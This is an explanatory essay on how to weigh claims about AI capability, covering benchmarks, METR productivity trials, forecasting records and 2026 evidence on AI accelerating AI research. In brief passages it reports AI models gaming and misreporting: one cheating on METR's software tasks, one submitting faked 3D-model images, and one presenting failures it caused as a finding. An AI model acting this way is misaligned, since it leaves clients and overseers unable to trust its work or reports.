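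Reports of what AI can do can mislead even when no vendor is dishonest. If ten thousand people try something that works 1% of the time, about a hundred will have a striking result to post online, and few of the others will post their failures.

Repeated attempts raise a score in a similar way. A model that succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a task has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Reporting the 89% is fair if something can easily pick out the attempt that worked, as a proof checker can. It would mislead the manager, who would have to read ten versions of a week-long program to find one that worked, if any did.

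A test can also overstate a model's ability if its questions have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model can really solve 40% of a type of problem, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions on the test. It gets those questions right and 40% of the rest, for a score of 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 58%. Developers can cause a milder version of this problem by training a model on exercises that closely resemble the test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares this to preparing a high school student specifically for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

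Some models cheat on tests, and if testers miss the cheating, it counts as success. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was caught cheating on METR's software tasks more often than any other publicly available model METR had tried in the same set-up. The test itself may also be faulty. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in its latest reviews of other people's benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI had verified one, found three flawed, and lacked enough published information to judge four more.

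Even a clean test needs many trials to establish high reliability. The rule of three, which gives an upper limit on a model's failure rate after a run with no failures, also gives a lower limit on its success rate. Suppose the manager wants a model that succeeds 95% of the time. If it completes twenty jobs out of twenty, the lower limit on its success rate is only 86%, because a model with that rate would still have a 5% chance of a perfect run. She would need 59 successes in a row to raise the limit to 95%. The jobs would also have to be independent of one another and typical of the work she has in mind.

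That many trials are easier to get in a game. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at its base difficulty. This is a proper reliability claim because it gives the task, the difficulty and the rate. It doesn't show how the models would do at harder settings, let alone at other kinds of planning.

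### The Remote Labor Index

A reliable model may still be of little use if the test leaves out the hard parts of a job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 240 whole projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on the freelance platform Upwork. The projects come from fields such as architecture, game development, product design, audio and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000. The researchers published only ten projects to guard against leaks.

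An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act over many steps, gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three people independently compare the result with the professional's version. They judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and whether it meets the brief at least as well as the professional's. The majority decides, and the share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. Work that is nearly good enough gets no credit. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

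In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Many failures were basic. Some agents delivered corrupt files, and a common fault was a video far shorter than the client wanted, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement was easy when almost everything failed. Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the work became more complex.

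The best score then rose quickly. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that three new models had all scored higher than any earlier model. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press account of the update, lists 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic published launch results for Claude Fable 5.2, which reached 41.3% at a high effort setting.

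Better models account for only part of that rise. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours and added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. It also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, against $50 for the others, because Fable 5 cost more to run. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects, but even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The set-up cannot explain the whole rise, since GPT-5.5 had the same time limit and the same kind of reviewer and scored less than half as much as Fable 5. Still, the scores are for whole systems, each made up of a model, its tools and a budget, which is also what an employer buys.

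The Center also tried replacing the human judges with AI, which would have made the benchmark much cheaper to run. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's automation rate almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its shape. Readers therefore need to know who or what marked open-ended work when they interpret its score.

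The 41.3% applies only to the kinds of projects that Mazeika and colleagues tested, not to remote work as a whole. They left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and some that their judging platform could not easily display, such as work on the server side of websites. Success on the index also depends little on how long a project takes a person, unlike in METR's time-horizon tests, so short projects are not necessarily safer to hand over.

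Whether a 41.3% success rate is useful depends on the cost of finding the failures. Suppose it takes an hour to brief the AI and check its work, and a person has to do the whole project from the beginning if the AI fails. For a project of 11.5 hours, trying the AI first takes an average of

1 + (1 − p) × 11.5 hours

of human time, where p is the AI's success rate. At 2.5% this comes to 12.2 hours, so it would be quicker not to bother. At 41.3% it comes to about 7.8 hours, a saving of nearly a third, even though the AI fails more often than not. The break-even point is a success rate of about 9%. The calculation ignores computing costs, which matter when the limit for one project can be $150 and the median freelancer charged $200. It also assumes that the check catches every failure and that failed work is worthless, when some of it may need only an hour's repair.

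Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, where partial success is easier to see. Hong, Burnham and Bye scored models on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, yet Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a token budget, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. The team had dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first try and Epoch had begun to automate it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including those two newer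 ones, met the employee standard.

### METR's developer experiments

The Remote Labor Index measures what AI can do alone, but most people who use AI at work use it as an assistant. Researchers can test whether it helps them by randomly assigning when they may use it. Becker, Rush and colleagues did this for METR between February and June 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

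Earlier experiments had found large benefits, but on artificial tasks. In one, programmers using AI were 56% faster at writing a very basic web server, a job that probably resembled many examples in the AI's training data. Other studies counted lines of code or changes submitted, and AI can increase both without programmers getting more done. Becker and colleagues instead recruited 16 experienced open-source developers. On average, they had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

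The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A computerised coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers had forecast that AI would cut their task time by 24%, and after the trial they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%.

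The developers could tell long tasks from short ones, since their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they never saw the comparison that would have corrected their estimates of AI's effect. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

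Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found some evidence for five: the developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their code so well that AI could add little, the projects were large and complex, the AI was often wrong, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors share. The trial had too few participants to establish how much each explanation mattered. Other analyses of the data also showed a slowdown. The researchers warned that AI might well speed people up on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might do so even in the setting studied.

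METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Trial | Developers | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

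Both of the later intervals include zero, so on their own they do not rule out that AI made no difference. But METR thought the true savings were probably larger than the table suggests, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

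Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 50% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six, or 23% overall. If the developer submits only those six, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of 5%. The coin toss makes the comparison fair for the submitted tasks, but it cannot correct for the ones left out.

The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some did not finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others had trouble saying how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the AI was running.

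In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks mattered. TFD found an overall speedup of 6% in METR's published data, with 12% for tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 25% for the developer who gained the most. The overall figure rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest gains. TFD chose assumptions that favoured a high answer and did not offer 20% as a best guess. The real figure could be higher still if the missing tasks were like the one that would take 2 hours instead of 20, but data from the tasks that developers did submit cannot show whether they were.

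### Asking people how much AI helps them

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI to answer one. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI.

METR also asked respondents how much more valuable AI had made their work, since speed and value can differ. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a week, but this adds little value if the display was hardly worth having. METR asked about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. With one wording, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

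METR gave several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Developers in its first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. They may have been correcting for this bias, though METR acknowledged that they may have overcorrected or may do different work. Seven people reported at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

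The respondents' estimate for March 2025 falls within the months when METR's first trial measured a slowdown. Both results can be right, because the survey respondents were different people, did a wider range of work, and estimated value instead of time. Even so, their recollections are weak evidence that AI was helping them that spring. The reported rise since then is a little more informative, because a person who always exaggerates by the same proportion will still report a rise when there is one. METR thought the survey's high averages were possible, but that people might have given lower figures if they had thought longer.

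### An old result quoted as current

The first trial soundly measured how the AI tools of early 2025 affected experienced developers working on large projects they knew well. Anyone who cites it in late 2026 to show that "AI slows programmers down" leaves out the date, the tools and the setting, which all affect the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) contrasts the slowdown with newer data suggesting that recent models speed developers up materially. The finding that people misjudge how much AI helps them may last longer, since it depends less on the model, but it too comes from 16 people.

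The manager could run a similar trial in her own firm. She has an advantage over METR because she can include every job that comes in during a month, instead of letting her engineers choose which to submit. For each job, she would toss a coin to decide whether they may use AI. She would have to count the time spent on later repairs and make sure the engineers finished the jobs they had to do without AI. A month of jobs would probably give her a wide confidence interval, but the result would apply to her own engineers, their usual work and the model they have now.

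## How much weight do experts, forecasters and AI companies deserve?

A firm can test the model it has now, but it needs forecasts to judge the one it will be able to buy in two years. The people who make these forecasts often disagree. Their earlier forecasts and what they stand to gain can help the firm decide how far to trust them.

### How to score a probability

Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't. Even a well-calibrated forecast can be unhelpful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

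The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. The penalty for each forecast is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the probability given, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Someone who is certain and wrong gets 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters gain nothing by shading their answers. If they believe the probability is q but announce p, the penalty they should expect is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

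Another method is to divide the probability that one forecaster gave to what happened by the probability that another gave. Someone who had trusted both equally can use the result, called a likelihood ratio, to decide how far to shift towards the one who did better. This method penalises overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. If two forecasters gave 2% and 0.02% to something that then happened, their Brier penalties would be almost the same (0.96 and 1.00), but the likelihood ratio would be 100.

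People are often overconfident in their forecasts about AI. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. When he asked how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of them, although anyone could have answered "0 to 100". He found the same overconfidence on every question.

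### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of them concerned tests of AI, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

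| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

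AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters' Brier penalty is about 0.95 and the experts' is 0.84, while a 50% forecast would have received 0.25. A 50% forecast gives the actual outcome about 22 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it (the likelihood ratio), and about 6 times the probability that the experts gave it.

That is a heavy loss, but it comes from one question. About one in 43 of the events that even well-calibrated forecasters put at 2.3% will happen. Someone who says 50% to everything does badly on unlikely events that don't happen, and after five of those the likelihood ratio would again favour the superforecasters.

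Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The experts generally expected faster technical progress, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate technology. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

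Another experiment found a similar weakness in forecasts about AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margins, and still did so in the second year, by which time machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting site, were the best calibrated.

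### Benjamin Todd's scorecard

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. When a company leader promised something in six months, he thought, someone who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

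| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks done with 80% success, in METR's tests | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
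| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast a score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

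The scorecard has limits. Todd graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's, and some of his early figures extended a trend and were not meant as formal predictions. The rows also come from different people answering different questions, so they cannot be combined into a score for each group. A median that turns out too low does not prove bad calibration if the forecaster's range included the result. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were inside his range or on course to be, and the other two were much too slow.

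The ranking may already be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than experts. The median superforecaster thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Both groups still underestimated short-term progress. They expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

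A forecaster's profession is also a poor guide. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on its panel and found statistically significant differences in only 32 of 408 comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 20.

### Many misses on one trend

On each of the four AI results from the 2022 tournament, the experts gave between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, the four ratios could be multiplied to give 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, and if one surprise explains them all, the evidence is worth little more than a single ratio of 2 or 3.

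Much the same is true of the misses on Todd's list. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress followed the new one. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a similar choice. In January she guessed that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time, when the old trend implied a little under 20 hours. By March, METR had already estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and she thought her guess was much too low.

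So these forecasters made one mistake, underestimating the pace of progress since 2024, and it affected their forecasts on many benchmarks. That is a good reason to take the faster trend seriously, but a weaker reason to expect the same people to underestimate progress again, since they have seen the trend too and many have adjusted. Forecasts of AI have not always underestimated progress, either. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found no overall bias in either direction.

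### From benchmarks to the economy

People who forecast benchmarks well may do worse on what AI does to the world. Epoch AI analysed forecasts for the end of 2025 made by 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on most other benchmarks. But they expected three leading AI companies to have a combined revenue rate of $16 billion, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

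So forecasters did not generally expect too little from AI, and raising every number would not correct their forecasts. Todd found that almost everyone expected slower progress in capabilities than occurred, but also notes that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Economic forecasts depend on what people do with AI as well as on what it can do. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about both. The experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they disagreed about the effects of very capable AI, and much less because they expected different rates of progress. The economists expected US growth of only about 3.5% a year even if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

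Suppose two people both think there is a 60% chance of AI that capable, but one puts the chance that it would then transform the economy at 20% and the other at 80%. Their overall probabilities of such a transformation are 12% and 48%. We could predict benchmark results perfectly and still not know which of them is right.

Participants who did well on the tournament's short-term questions did not differ consistently from other participants in their views about catastrophic risks over the rest of the century. Their record so far is therefore little help in choosing between those views.

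### Announced walls and promised dates

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an article called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind today's language models. Marcus argued that size alone would not make the networks reliable, and that researchers should combine them with methods based on explicit rules.

The forecast in the headline failed, as the Olympiad result and the table above show. The argument underneath is harder to judge. Progress since then has come from bigger networks but also, as Todd points out, from reinforcement learning, more computing when answering, and better scaffolds. Models still make careless mistakes. A predicted wall with no date or measurement is hard to test, because anyone who believes in it can say it is still ahead. Marcus made a claim that was easier to check in July 2025,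 when Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted striking progress in mathematics and Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

Company leaders have erred in the other direction. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and in twelve months "may" be writing essentially all of it. In Fortune's coverage of the forecast, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025), the caption under Amodei's photograph replaced "may" with a definite prediction that AI would be writing all code within a year.

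Amodei did not say whose code he meant. If he meant everybody's, he was wrong, as ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded when the six months were up. In October 2025 he said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether AI wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, he replied that it did on many teams, but "not uniformly".

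Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated, partly from private conversations with Anthropic staff, that AI wrote about half of the lines that went into the company's shared code. Counting every throwaway script would bring the share closer to 90%, but few people would take the forecast to mean that. Redwood guessed that the 90% mark would come 9 to 15 months after the forecast.

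In January 2026, between ten and eleven months after Amodei's prediction, Fortune (2026) reported a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who said that AI now wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. If Cherny was right, then for Anthropic, Amodei's date was several months too early and his looser statement about twelve months was about right. That fits Todd's advice to move company leaders' dates later without dismissing them. However, the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. Redwood Research guessed that engineers with AI writing 90% of their code would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

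Other leaders' forecasts have done worse. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five well-known predictions whose dates have passed and counts four as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Because the site picks the most prominent predictions, the 20% success rate doesn't measure how accurate leaders are in general. Some of the predictions are also too vague to score properly. Musk actually called this outcome "increasingly likely", which gives no probability to put into the Brier formula.

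### What incentives do to a statement

Amodei runs a company that benefits if people think AI is progressing fast. This makes him more likely to say it is even if it isn't, though he may still be right.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that AI writes 90% of a company's code, and then hears the company's head say in an interview that it does. She estimates a 90% chance that he would say this if it were true, and a 45% chance that he would say it if it were false, because the claim is good for business and nobody has defined "code". His statement is then twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 2), so her probability rises from 40% to 57%. If he had nothing to gain, and the chance of him saying it falsely were only 9%, the ratio would be 10 and her probability would rise to 87%.

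The incentive also makes silence more informative. If the head of the company has an easy chance to make the claim and does not, the ratio is 10% divided by 55%, or 0.18, and her probability falls to 11%. This works only for claims a company would like to make. She learns much less from its silence about a dangerous ability, since it may have reasons to keep quiet whether or not the ability exists.

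The form of a claim also affects how much weight it deserves. Redwood Research trusts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that describe a model and its tests, more than remarks in interviews, because more people check the system card claims. Those checks make a false claim less likely to be published.

Sceptics have incentives too. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed this. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it had an incentive to object whether or not the finding was sound. But anyone can check the reason it gave, which was that the institute had compared the latest AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024 and had to estimate how people would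 do now.

A contest in which AI and people forecast at the same time avoids that problem. In one run by Metaculus, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). AI forecasts are therefore now worth consulting alongside human ones. Alexander warns in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that nobody yet knows how far this success extends to less ordinary questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

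### Dan Williams's responsible scepticism

Some people expect AI to take over most AI research within a few years, quickly become far more capable than any human, and then transform the world. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) is sceptical of this view but thinks many of its critics have been irresponsible. Williams thinks a responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, does not deny abilities that it has or is clearly about to have, and does not confidently predict that progress in deep learning is about to stall.

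One of his reasons for doubt is that changes this large and fast have almost never happened, so the claim needs very strong evidence. This is a sound use of Bayes' rule, but the starting probability depends on what one compares the claim with. It looks very improbable compared with the whole of economic history, but less so compared with recent forecasts about AI, since an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 also seemed far-fetched to the superforecasters before it happened.

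Williams concedes that he knows of no argument that refutes the people he disagrees with. He thinks sceptics therefore have to accept that those people may be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on what societies decide. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only how fast and how far AI will go, not its direction.

The second concession is smaller than it sounds, because "AI will become much more capable" would count as correct whether progress was slow or fast, so a forecaster deserves little credit for getting it right. But it does shift the argument to dates and amounts, which people can score. The first concession matters more for anyone making plans, because a sceptic who takes it seriously has to say how probable the other view is. Williams's position is compatible with a probability of 5% or 30%, and these could call for quite different precautions,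 if such rough numbers should guide policy at all.

### Combining sources that disagree

Suppose a planner at a college that trains programmers wants to know how likely it is that, by the end of 2027, AI will be able to do self-contained programming tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, with 80% success. She should first check that her sources address that question. Even careful surveys can get this wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute revised a report on its expert panel after critics pointed out that, in one question, it had asked what share of the panel would choose each of three descriptions of AI progress in 2030, rather than how likely each one was.

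Next she extends a simple trend to get a starting estimate, because such trends are hard to beat. Todd expected AI to manage tasks of about six hours at this level of success by the end of 2026, and thought in October that this was on track. Getting from 6 hours to 40 takes about 2.7 doublings. Williams cites two rates for METR's 50% measure, a doubling every seven months since 2019 and one every three to four months since 2024. If the 80% measure grows at the same pace, AI would reach 40 hours in the summer of 2028 at the slower rate and in October 2027 at the faster one. Her deadline falls between those dates, so her starting estimate is 50%.

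Next she considers people's forecasts. The head of an AI company has said "within six months". She stretches that to between six and eighteen months, which also gives about 50%. The expert panel's forecasts from the spring imply closer to 10%, but its short-term forecasts proved too low almost immediately, so she raises that to 20%.

Before averaging, she checks which of these estimates rest on the same evidence. The company head seems to be extending the same trend she did, so she counts the two of them as one source at 50%, against the panel's 20%. In odds, these are 1 and 0.25. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives odds of 0.5, or 33%. If she had counted the company head separately, she would have multiplied three odds and taken the cube root, which gives 39% with no new evidence.

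She should also be selective when she adds sources. In the Metaculus contest, a team of the ten best AI forecasters did about as well as the professionals, while a team of all 274 did far worse. A good record should count for more if it comes from similar questions, and a record on benchmarks is relevant to her question. If the college asked how many programmers employers will want in 2028, she would need other evidence and probably other people.

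She keeps the 20% and the 50% next to her 33% because the gap between them shows how unsettled the question is. She also writes down the exact claim, the date and her reasons. In January 2028 she can work out her Brier penalty, which will be 0.44 if AI has reached the mark and 0.11 if it has not.

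## How was it judged in 2026 whether AI is speeding up AI research?

The planner's estimate rests on how quickly AI has improved so far. If AI has begun to speed up the research that produces new models, dates based on past trends will be too late, and developers will have less time to prepare safeguards. In 2026 several groups tried to find out whether this was happening. Most of the evidence came from one company, Anthropic, and much of it is still secret.

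### Code, researchers and models

People who say that AI is speeding up AI research may mean that more code is being produced, that researchers are getting more useful research done in a day, or that models are improving faster. Code is the easiest to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Researchers' output should rise by less than the amount of code, because researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to one another. The pace of model improvement should rise by even less, because it also depends on the computing power available for training and experiments.

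Judging whether AI is speeding up a company's research also requires a baseline, which can be the company's past pace or the pace it would have today without AI. If good ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need AI's help just to keep up its old pace. AI would then be speeding up its research compared with having no AI, but a graph of its models' scores would still be a straight line. Whether this counts as "recursive self-improvement" depends on the definition. METR (2026) explained in July that everyone takes the term to mean that better models help to produce better models, but some people apply it to any such feedback and others only to strong feedback.

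Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. Overall progress must be running, or be expected to run, at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI's automation of the research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

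Anthropic treats this factor of two as a possible early warning of a runaway process. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's description of that process as equivalent to scaling up AI by between a thousand and ten billion times within a year.

### METR's May review

Early in the year, Anthropic was asking whether AI could replace its researchers. In its February risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job, and that the risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research was therefore very low. Most of the company's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

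In May, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR agreed that the risk from automated research and development was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it.

METR's main complaint was about one survey question. Anthropic had asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought the follow-up and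 the survey's wording might have nudged people towards lower answers, though it had no reason to believe Anthropic had pressed them hard.

METR also objected to the logic, arguing that AI could speed up research enormously without replacing researchers, for instance if it wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

It accepted the conclusion anyway because it had other evidence. METR had tested the model itself, and people had been using it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. An example with invented numbers shows how much more the lack of reports could matter than the survey. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that the model can automate such a field. She thinks the chance that staff would answer as they did is 90% if it can't and 60% if it can. The survey then lowers her estimate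 only to 14%. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that a model with this ability could be in public use for months without anyone reporting it, the lack of reports lowers her estimate further, to under 2%.

But when Anthropic released the model, it could not have had evidence from months of public use. Nobody can get that evidence for a model that stays inside the company, and by August Anthropic had such a model.

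### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August risk report described an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not intend to release it. According to Mowshowitz, two of Anthropic's measures differed on how big an advance it was. On the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. CoBench tests whether a model can find the causes of past technical problems inside Anthropic. Model 2 scored 62.8% on it, against 50.3% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a score of about 85% would indicate a model able to replace its research staff.

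In the report, Anthropic also estimated how much AI was speeding up its work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the published version with the private one that METR read. Publicly, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

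The gap between 1.97 and 2 is meaningful only if the measurement is extremely precise. If, for illustration, the true figure follows a bell curve centred on 1.97 with a standard deviation of 25% (about 0.49), the chance that it exceeds 2 is about 48%. With a standard deviation of 1%, the chance would be about 6%, and "not yet" would be a fair summary.

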